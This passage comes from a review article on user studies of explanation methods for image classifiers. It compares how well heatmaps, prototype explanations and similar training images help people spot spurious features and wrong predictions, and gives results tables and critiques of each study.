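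The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

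| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations had also guessed at other features. Afterward, they were much more certain that snow determined the output.

No group answered twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from seeing the photographs a second time. But an increase from 12 to 25 is large, and Colin and colleagues' experiment, which had a separate baseline group, also found a clear benefit from explanations on a similar husky classifier.

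Automatic tests confirm that heatmaps can contain the necessary information. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It learned the backgrounds so well that, when shown them without an animal, it classified 97 per cent as the animal they had been paired with. The researchers then compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with a reference map derived from the background alone, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

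### Deciding whether a model is ready to sell

Spotting a spurious feature is useful only if people act on it. To test whether they do, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most with machine learning experience, to play the role of quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, then rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

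One model worked normally, and another had been trained on images that showed each of ten dog breeds against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and Great Pyrenees on snow. The other three conditions were a model trained on random labels, a model with a randomly reset final layer, and a normal model shown breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected these three and mainly cited the wrong labels, so they could have rejected them without heatmaps.

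The background model is the real test of the heatmaps. Its labels were presumably right, since the dogs appeared in front of the same backgrounds as in training. These are the average ratings:

| Heatmap | Normal model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, people rated the background model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal one. Most said the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the background model slightly higher, so those heatmaps did not help them recognize the problem.

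The paper's abstract states that "subjects fail to identify defective models using attributions", which seems too harsh for two of the three methods. Still, ratings of the background model varied widely, and some participants would have sold it. Nobody rated the models without heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of the drop in ratings came from the photographs themselves. Four pictures as odd as a beagle in a canyon might make a tester suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely more on heatmaps when they know less about the images than they do about dogs and can't easily check the labels.

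### False alarms

Heatmaps can also suggest that a network relies on something it doesn't use. Kim and colleagues found this problem when testing concept activation vectors. They wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture. In others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained a network on each set and tested it on photographs without captions. All the networks could still recognize cabs, so the researchers concluded that, for cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the caption.

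Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then each saw heatmaps from one of two networks, one trained on captions that always matched and the other on captions that were always random. For each type of object and each of two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, a worker looked at four photographs with heatmaps. They then rated how important the image and the caption each were to the network, and how confident they felt.

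Workers using the heatmaps correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one attribution method led workers to the right answer, the other did not. For cab images and the network trained with matching captions, workers thought the caption mattered more than the image.

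That last answer may be partly right, because a network that can recognise a cab without a caption might still rely mainly on the caption when there is one. But this doesn't explain why workers saw no clear difference in importance between the image and the caption for the network with random captions, which were no help in classifying the images. Kim and colleagues contrast the heatmaps with TCAV scores, which matched the networks' behaviour. The workers rated only heatmaps, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people would read TCAV scores more accurately.

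Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured false alarms more systematically. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every image of one class.

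They checked whether a network relied on the feature by adding it to new images. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an image $x$ without the feature, $s(x)$ the same image with the feature added, and $j$ the class that had the feature in training. The spurious score is

$$P\big(f(s(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding a tag changes 90 out of 100 outputs from another class to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers treated a network as relying on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class.

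They then used the structural similarity index again to measure how closely heatmaps matched a map marking only the added feature. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as a weak match, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as strong. Guided Backprop is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network.

| Images, added feature and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
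|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands, blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Dogs, tag, network relies on it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag, network ignores it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs, blur, network relies on it | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

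On dogs, the heatmaps marked the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it as when it relied on it. With the plain gradient, the heatmap matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. A developer who saw that heatmap would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on the tag. The tag may stand out because it has sharp edges, as the captions in Kim and colleagues' experiment did, and gradient methods tend to pick up sharp edges whether or not they matter to the network.

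Guided Backprop matched the tag best, but it also raised the strongest false alarms. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues had found that replacing the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers barely changed Guided Backprop's heatmaps. Such heatmaps mostly depict the image and show little about the network.

The blur scores are less certain than the tag scores because an appendix to the 2022 paper also lists much higher blur scores for hands, up to 0.92, which conflict with those in the table. Only the low scores fit the paper's conclusion that heatmaps do not reliably reveal blur.

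### Known tags and unknown blurs

Suppose an engineer receives a network that estimates bone age and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. She has to take several steps to discover this from heatmaps.

1. She has to look at an X-ray with a tag. If 2 per cent of her X-rays have one, the chance that a random 20 include any is $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$, or one in three.
2. She has to look at the heatmap for the right class. The tag counts towards "pre-puberty", so a heatmap for "late puberty" may not mark it.
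3. The heatmap has to mark the tag, which is possible because the tag occupies a definite place in the image.
4. She has to recognise the marked object and know that it has nothing to do with bone age.
5. She has to rule out a false alarm.

An engineer who already suspects the tag can skip the search by selecting X-rays with tags and asking for the "pre-puberty" heatmap. A visible, localized feature also makes the next two steps easy, because the red patch covers one small object, separate from the hand, that she can name.

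Blur is hard to detect with a heatmap, even for someone who suspects it. The blur covers the whole background, and a heatmap can't show that the classifier relies on how sharp the background is. Even if the heatmap marked the background perfectly, the engineer would probably look for an object there and find none. In the experiments, the heatmaps mostly failed to mark the blurred area.

Heatmaps of images without the feature might still give the engineer a hint, but the engineer has no normal version of the network to compare with. On hand X-rays without tags, heatmaps from three of the methods matched only weakly (0.35 to 0.39) between a normal network and one that relied on tags. But two normal networks trained from different random weights would probably also produce somewhat different heatmaps.

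The students who saw the huskies had no warning about snow either, but snow was in about half of their photographs and filled much of the background, and both mistakes fit the idea that the classifier relied on it. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heatmaps can confirm an obvious suspicion, but it provides little evidence about whether they reveal features that nobody would think of.

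In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge by warning only some of the 200 participants about possible spurious features. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. Some saw only the model's outputs, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training images with the most influence on the output. The table gives the median ratings.

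| What participants saw besides the outputs | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

When people had no warning, none of the explanations led them to reject the spurious model. Heatmaps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. This suggests the heatmaps raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 means people were undecided, and an undecided tester might still approve the model.

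More surprisingly, the warning did not help people with heatmaps, whose median rating of the spurious model stayed at 3. If a known feature is easier to find, they should have become more critical. The false alarms may explain this, because people who had learned that heatmaps mark many different things would not take one red tag very seriously. But medians on a five-point scale are crude. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious model a point higher than the normal one, which can only be noise or a quirk of the images.

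### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In a test on simple shapes, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on the measure for known features, but a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. The similarity scores in the earlier table may therefore depend heavily on the kind of image, which is a good reason to give more weight to the study with people.

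Cardozo and colleagues asked instead whether the two kinds of network could be distinguished at all by their explanations. They trained 100 networks that relied on an added feature and 100 that did not. The feature was a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the whole image. They then trained a second classifier, the detector, on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to identify which kind a heatmap came from, and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks.

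In theory, the detector's average error (its cross-entropy loss, in bits) shows how much the heatmaps give away. For a perfect detector,

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of heatmaps. It is 0 if heatmaps from the two kinds of network look alike in every respect and 1 if no heatmap could have come from both. The real detectors were often not good enough for this formula to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead. A detector that learns nothing scores 50 per cent.

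The results below are for Integrated Gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes. "Unrelated images" belong to other classes and do not contain the added feature.

| Added feature | dSprites, all images (%) | dSprites, unrelated images (%) | 3dshapes, all images (%) | 3dshapes, unrelated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
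| Noise | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

On 3dshapes, the detector could almost always detect a network's reliance on the feature from the heatmap of an unrelated image. Cardozo and colleagues point out that a person looking at these heatmaps would see nothing suspicious. Training had apparently changed how the networks processed even images without the feature.

This result does not contradict the studies with people, because the experiment had no human participants. It measures how much information the heatmaps contain, which people may be unable to extract. Unlike an engineer, the detector also learned from 140 networks labelled with the right answer, and the test networks had the same feature as the training ones. An engineer who could build such a training set would already have a feature in mind, so she could add it to some images and see whether the outputs change. The result would be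 more useful if a detector trained on squares and stripes also recognised networks that relied on blur or on hospital tags.

### How developers search for faults

Developers rarely judge a model by examining one heatmap at a time. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) note that little is known about which explanations help at which stage of finding bugs, although people often present them as an obvious tool for the task. In their study, people combined visual and textual explanations, explored the data and made queries in no standard order. Balayn and colleagues recommend interactive tools that guide the search. A related paper by Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, *Faulty or Ready?*, also starts from the observation that little is known about how practitioners look for failures in vision models.

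People find wrong features largely by noticing repetition. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes how an engineer who is surprised several times for a similar reason can infer a general weakness in the model, but the engineer first has to find such cases among thousands of images. *Shared Interest* (2022) scores how well a heatmap agrees with human reasoning, so that an analyst can sort the images and start with those where the two disagree most. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments on text, people were much better at picking the more reliable of two classifiers when an algorithm chose examples that covered the important features than when they saw random examples.

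With other tools, people judge a set of features that the model uses. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in six debugging sessions, which covered two kinds of concept-based model and two datasets. Users of these tools don't have to work out what a red patch on a heatmap refers to, but they still need to know which concepts are irrelevant to the task.

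A developer's expectations can lead her to miss a real problem or see one that isn't there. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues observed over-reliance among people who saw explanations, and called it confirmation bias. Similarly, a developer who assumes that her network is sound may be satisfied by a heatmap that marks the hand. If she suspects the hospital tag, she will look at X-rays with tags, where a heatmap may mark the tag even though the network ignores it. Her suspicion makes heatmaps easier to use, but it also makes a false alarm more convincing.

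She can find out whether the classifier relies on the tag without using a heatmap. She can paste the tag onto X-rays that lack one and count how many outputs change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to calculate the spurious score. This test only works for a feature she has already thought of and can add or remove. A heatmap can suggest a feature to test, as it did for the students who had not thought of snow, but she should change the image before concluding that the classifier relies on that feature.

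## Do prototypes and similar training images help more than heatmaps?

In the few experiments that compare prototypes or similar training images with heatmaps, neither kind of explanation is consistently more helpful. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, three similar training images worked better than heatmaps on everyday objects but not on dog breeds. The results of HIVE, which covers more kinds of explanation, are equally mixed. When a heatmap marks the background, a developer still has to guess what about the background matters. A matching patch or photograph from the training set might make this easier, because it gives her something to compare.

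### Four explanations, two tasks

For HIVE, Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in total. They tested two heatmap methods on the CUB bird dataset and ImageNet, and two prototype methods on CUB only.

The heatmap methods were Grad-CAM, which explains an existing network, and BagNet, a classifier that produces heatmaps as it classifies. BagNet scores small regions of the photograph separately for each class, adds up each class's scores, and outputs the class with the highest total. Its heatmap for a class shows each region's score for that class.

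The prototype methods were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoPNet adds up a photograph's similarities to patches of training images. ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree. At each node, it compares the photograph with one patch and takes one branch if the similarity exceeds a threshold and the other if it doesn't, until it reaches a species.

Kim and colleagues had to simplify both prototype methods. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten patches with their source photographs, ten heatmaps, and a similarity score and weight for each patch. Participants saw only the matched pairs of regions. The ProtoTree for birds has 511 decision nodes, and a path can have up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. In the main study, participants saw most of the path and made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether each patch was present in the photograph.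 Even simplified, the ProtoPNet study took people 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM study.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and picked the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks, so that people could not answer from what they already knew about birds or everyday objects.

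### People accepted most wrong predictions

The table shows how often participants in the agreement task believed a prediction was right. A useful explanation should lead them to believe right predictions much more often than wrong ones.

| Images and explanation | Accepted right predictions (%) | Accepted wrong predictions (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
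| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

On average, participants accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet had the largest gap on birds, but BagNet came close, and ProtoTree did no better than Grad-CAM. The order of the two heatmap methods reversed between birds and ImageNet. With 50 people per study, each acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly six to ten percentage points, so the exact order of the methods is unreliable.

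Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, arguing that people tend to believe a prediction once they see an explanation for it. The study cannot establish this, because no participants judged predictions without an explanation. People may accept most predictions even without one. In the 2021 dog experiment, participants who saw only the label and a confidence score accepted 58.3 per cent of the wrong labels, almost the same share.

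### Choosing among four explanations

In the distinction task, guessing would give 25 per cent. Participants averaged about 40 per cent across all the methods and conditions, but the results varied widely. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four classes the classifier had chosen. These are the results for birds:

| Question and type of prediction | Grad-CAM (% correct) | BagNet (% correct) | ProtoPNet (% correct) | ProtoTree (% correct) |
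|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? (classifier right) | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Which class is correct? (classifier wrong) | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Which class did the classifier choose? (classifier right) | 69.2 | 50.4 | – | – |
| Which class did the classifier choose? (classifier wrong) | 53.6 | 30.0 | – | – |

When the classifier was right, people with Grad-CAM picked the correct species much more often than people with either prototype method, but this doesn't show that Grad-CAM helped them recognise correct predictions. When the classifier was wrong, people with Grad-CAM did no better than guessing at finding the true species, yet more than half could still tell which species the classifier had chosen. The heatmap for that species apparently looked more convincing than the other three. Anyone who picked the most convincing heatmap would therefore choose the classifier's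 prediction, whether or not it was correct.

The prototype methods might have the same weakness, but Kim and colleagues tested them in this task only on photographs that the classifier got right. The results therefore don't show whether prototypes help people catch errors better than Grad-CAM does. Each method also had its own classifier and display, so the scores don't isolate the effect of showing prototypes instead of heatmaps.

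The low BagNet scores are surprising because participants only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and the least blue to find the class BagNet had chosen. They succeeded only half the time when BagNet was right and 30 per cent of the time when it was wrong, probably because the heatmaps for its top few classes look very similar. So an explanation can be too hard to read by eye even when it shows exactly how a classifier reached its output.

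On ImageNet, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps found the correct class 51.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. When Kim and colleagues told participants the true class of the photograph, accuracy fell slightly. The researchers suggest that people who knew the class looked for the heatmap that covered the object best, which was not always the right one.

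All of these comparisons are with chance. Kim and colleagues say that a group without explanations would have had no basis for answering, since the class names were hidden. This is a good reason in the distinction task, where that group couldn't have told the four unnamed options apart. But in practice, a birder sees the species name and often a confidence score, and can compare the bird with a field guide. Beating chance in HIVE shows that an explanation contains some usable information, but not that it adds anything to what the birder already has.

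### What looks similar to a person

Prototype explanations depend on people seeing the same resemblance the network measures. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each pair of matched regions looked, then compared the ratings with the networks' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues correlated ranks and treated a negative value as agreement, presumably because rank 1 was the closest match. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12). They conclude that there is a gap between people and the network here too, but this is weaker evidence than the ProtoTree result. Both correlations are in the direction of some agreement, and the p-values are consistent with only ten data points, perhaps one for each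 prototype of a species. With so few points, a moderate correlation can easily miss statistical significance.

ProtoTree's poor results were evidently not caused by people misunderstanding decision trees. Kim and colleagues gave participants a simple example tree with questions, and participants answered 86.5 per cent correctly. In another version of the agreement task, participants named the first step of ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. They judged 52.8 per cent of predictions correctly, compared with 53.6 per cent in the original version, and neither result was significantly better than guessing. A person who doesn't see the resemblance at a node cannot check that step, even if she understands how the tree works.

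### How much accuracy people would give up

At the end of each study, participants said how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over the one with explanations. On average, they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds for education, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for a self-driving car.

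ProtoPNet is at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same type, a smaller loss than participants said they would accept in exchange for explanations, even for bird identification. But the question was hypothetical, and their answers had no consequences for them. It is also odd that they would give up the most accuracy for a self-driving car, where losing 10.9 points could mean many more accidents. Some people may value explanations most when mistakes are serious because they expect explanations to help them catch mistakes, but the results of the agreement task give little support for that expectation.

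People also overestimated how well they understood the methods. Their rating of their own understanding, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.8 after they finished the task to 3.5 after they saw their score. Several said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better.

### Davoodi's objections and experiments

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE's design treats prototype methods unfairly. They have several objections:

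- HIVE covers only two prototype methods and one set of images for them, so it says little about prototypes in general.
- It asks people for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people understand the options differently.
- It measures the quality of prototypes by whether people find the correct species, although they may know nothing about the differences between 200 kinds of birds.
- It draws a rectangle around each patch, as ProtoPNet does. The rectangle can take in part of the bird when the network actually responded to the background.
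- It sorts the prototypes by species and hides their similarity scores, whereas the network uses the scores of all its prototypes together.

The points about the rectangles and the hidden scores are the most serious, because they mean participants were judging something different from the network's calculation. The objection about species is less convincing, because HIVE set out to test whether explanations help ordinary users judge predictions, and an explanation that helps only people who can already identify the bird does little for them.

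Davoodi and colleagues then ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk. They tested six prototype classifiers and ACE, a method that collects similar image segments into concepts but doesn't classify anything. The images showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. Participants saw an outline around the area where the heatmap exceeded 70 per cent, instead of a rectangle.

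The first experiment tested the prototypes on their own. Participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one, "both" or "none". They had to imagine somebody pointing to the marked region and saying, for example, that the picture shows a bird because of that part. The second experiment showed each prototype next to the region it had matched in a new photograph. Participants compared two such pairs and chose the one whose prototype and region were conceptually more similar, or again chose "both" or "none".

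In the third experiment, participants guessed the classifier's output for a photograph. They saw the ten prototypes with the highest similarity scores and the regions these had matched. Each prototype had a number representing its class and a confidence level relative to the strongest match.

| Method | Prototype acceptable (%) | Matched region similar (%) | Output guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
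| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

TesNet, which trains the prototypes of a class to differ from one another, came first in both experiments on patches. But even with TesNet, people saw a resemblance in fewer than half the pairs. These results support HIVE's finding that people's judgments of similarity differ from networks' similarity scores. The experiments covered more methods and more kinds of images than HIVE did, and used a simpler question.

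The similarity figures may be somewhat too low. People were told to pick the pair whose regions were more similar to each other, so some may not have picked a similar pair because the other pair was even more similar. ProtoPNet's share ranged from 31 to 49 per cent, depending on which method it was compared with.

Davoodi and colleagues explain why a classifier can work well even when its prototypes don't resemble the image regions they are matched to. Suppose a network has one prototype for foxes and one for wolves, and a photograph of a fox lies at a distance of 8 from the fox prototype and 11 from the wolf prototype. Neither is close, so a person would see no resemblance, but the network outputs "fox" because 8 is less than 11. ProtoPNet's training encourages each photograph to lie close to at least one prototype, but the output can be right even if the match is poor. In an extreme case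 they observed, TesNet classified the seven animal groups with about 88 per cent accuracy using only seven prototypes, although the matched regions looked very different from the prototypes.

### Why guessing the output was so easy

Participants scored 85 to 96 per cent in the third experiment, while people with ProtoPNet in HIVE found the correct class only 54.5 per cent of the time. These scores are not directly comparable because the tasks were different. In Davoodi's experiment, participants could see the prototypes' class numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 12, including the four strongest matches, a participant could guess "12" without looking at the pictures. This tested whether people could add up the evidence the network supplied. In HIVE, participants had to judge from the pictures which set of matches was the most convincing.

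The third experiment also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the classifier's output. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet could make most of their decisions on birds with ten prototypes. ProtoPool, which shares each prototype among several classes, has 202 prototypes. It made the same decision as with all of them only 12 per cent of the time when it used ten, and 39 per cent when it used 100. On the photographs that remained, people still guessed ProtoPool's output correctly less than half the time, probably because each prototype came with three class numbers instead of one.

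This check is useful for designers because it exposed a problem in ProtoPool. But it provides little evidence about whether someone who studies ProtoPNet's explanations could predict its output for a new photograph without a list of matches.

Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the third experiment because its tree did not fit the design. They add that HIVE had already found the tree structure interpretable. That finding holds for a simple example tree, but people who used ProtoTree's own explanations to judge predictions did not do significantly better than chance.

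### Recognising classes and parts

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people recognise what a prototype shows. Fifteen people saw prototypes from ten ImageNet classes and had to guess which class the prototypes belonged to. They were right 98 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 per cent for ProtoTree.

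The task is easy with ProtoPNet here because its prototypes for an everyday object often show most of the object. Two of the ten prototypes for "snowmobile" show the whole vehicle. In ProtoTree, no prototype is reserved for a single class. The first patches on a path are the same for many classes and often show something unrelated, so a reader could mistake the path to "snowmobile" for the path to "airplane" until she reached a patch with snow.

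People may recognise a class even when many of its prototypes explain it poorly. When the same participants saw each prototype with its class name, they found only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues had also noticed that many prototypes were near-duplicates or patches of background. They found that ProtoPNet's matches could change for reasons a person would consider irrelevant. When they rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of its closest prototypes was a patch of background from a photograph of another species.

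The most recent study, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), tests a method designed to avoid some of these problems. The method divides an image into regions and assigns each to exactly one of 1,024 visual concepts, such as a wheel or a beak. It learns these concepts from the features of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, without class labels or text. A classifier can then use the resulting description, which contains at most 16 concepts per image.

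In the user study, 120 people evaluated prototypes from DisParQ and two other methods, PIP-Net and CFM, on birds, cars and a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled parts. They first rated how consistently a prototype captured the same part of an object, from 1 to 5, and DisParQ scored significantly higher than the other two. They then saw a new image with four marked regions and picked the one that matched the prototype. They were right 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

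The matching question is a better test than the rating because it has a correct answer and people must apply what they have learned to a new image. The answers show that people can often work out which part a prototype stands for. But neither question involved a classifier's output, so the study doesn't show that knowing the parts helps anyone predict the output or spot a mistake. Someone may correctly identify a prototype as "wheel" and still not know whether the wheel made the classifier output "taxi" or barely affected it. Pardyl and colleagues can estimate this by removing a concept from the description and measuring how much the class score drops. A future study could test whether that information helps people predict outputs.

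### Matched patches and confidence scores

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested whether similar training images, with and without matched patches, help people more than a confidence score alone. The 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of method and image set, accepted or rejected labels from ImageNet or CUB classifiers, and half the labels were wrong.

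One group saw only the label and confidence score from ResNet-50, an ordinary neural network. A second group saw predictions from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the 20 most similar training images and outputs the most common class among them. As an explanation, this group also saw up to five of those 20 images, all from the predicted class.

The other groups saw classifiers that take the 50 most similar training images and rank them again by comparing small patches. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr compare the patches slightly differently, but both base the new ranking on the five best-matching pairs. If a photograph of an ibex against a cloudy sky resembles pictures of parachutes overall, matching the patches on the animal can still move pictures of ibexes up the ranking. The explanation shows up to five training images with boxes around the matched patches. Two further groups saw the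 same kind of explanation without the boxes.

| What participants saw besides the label and confidence score | ImageNet (% correct) | Birds (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ResNet-50) | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr images without boxes | 77.72 | 64.12 |
| EMD-Corr images with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 |
| CHM-Corr images without boxes | 77.56 | 65.72 |
| CHM-Corr images with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 |

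On ImageNet, the group shown only a confidence score did better than every group shown explanations. On birds, both groups shown matched patches did significantly better than the confidence-only group, by two to four points, while ordinary nearest neighbours did not help. The boxes seem to have caused the improvement on birds, since scores with each method were three to four points lower without them.

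Nguyen and colleagues point out that each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different images, which may have affected accuracy. The confidence scores also differed, because ResNet-50's score was the probability it gave to its top class, while the other classifiers' score was the share of the 20 training images that belonged to the predicted class. If ResNet-50's score was a better guide to its mistakes, its users would have had an advantage unrelated to explanations. This could explain why the 2021 experiment, in which everyone judged the same classifier, found that neighbours helped on ImageNet.

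The baseline was also fairly hard to beat, because before every question all the groups saw three training images of the predicted ImageNet class or six of the predicted bird species. The nearest neighbours could therefore help only if they showed something that those images did not.

CHM-Corr's matched patches helped people tell right bird labels from wrong ones. People with only a confidence score accepted 89.9 per cent of right labels and 58.8 per cent of wrong ones. With the patches, they accepted fewer of both, at 86.0 and 46.6 per cent, but the gap grew from 31 to 39 points. In one example, two classifiers mislabelled a bird as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's patches rejected it.

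Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the patch-based ranking picks more varied images, so people see more differences between the photograph and the predicted species. They also suspect that people lose confidence when a box marks useless background, which would mean that some of the benefit comes from matches that look bad.

They also calculated what would happen if software automatically accepted high-confidence labels and people judged only the rest. On ImageNet, adding people raised accuracy by 2.52 points for ResNet-50 without explanations and by 2.53 points for CHM-Corr with boxes. On birds, people added 0.77 points to CHM-Corr but only 0.07 to ResNet-50. However, CHM-Corr is a less accurate classifier, and even with people's help it reached 86.25 per cent on birds, below the 87.38 per cent that ResNet-50 achieved alone.

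### Showing the alternatives

Similar training images from the predicted species can only show that a photograph resembles that species. A person who sees five Caspian terns next to a similar bird cannot tell whether the bird looks even more like an elegant tern. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, showed one similar photograph from each of the classifier's five most probable species instead of five from the most probable one.

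*PCNN* partly bases this idea on a misread figure. People in the 2022 study who saw neighbours accepted 66.8 per cent of the wrong bird labels, not the 81.5 per cent that *PCNN* reports, which was their acceptance rate for all labels. The correct rate is still high enough to justify looking for a better method.

Sixty people without bird expertise each judged 30 labels. Thirty-three of them saw five images of the classifier's top species, and the other 27 saw one image from each of five species. The researchers sampled the photographs from a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

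| Images shown | Accepted right labels (%) | Rejected wrong labels (%) | Overall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the top species | 90.99 | 22.28 | 54.55 |
| One from each of the top five species | 79.78 | 49.31 | 64.58 |

People who saw the alternatives caught more than twice as many errors, but they also rejected more correct labels. The net effect depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The one in this study was right on 88.6 per cent of ordinary test photographs. At that rate, showing the alternatives would change people's accuracy by

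$$0.886 \times (79.8 - 91.0) + 0.114 \times (49.3 - 22.3) \approx -6.8$$

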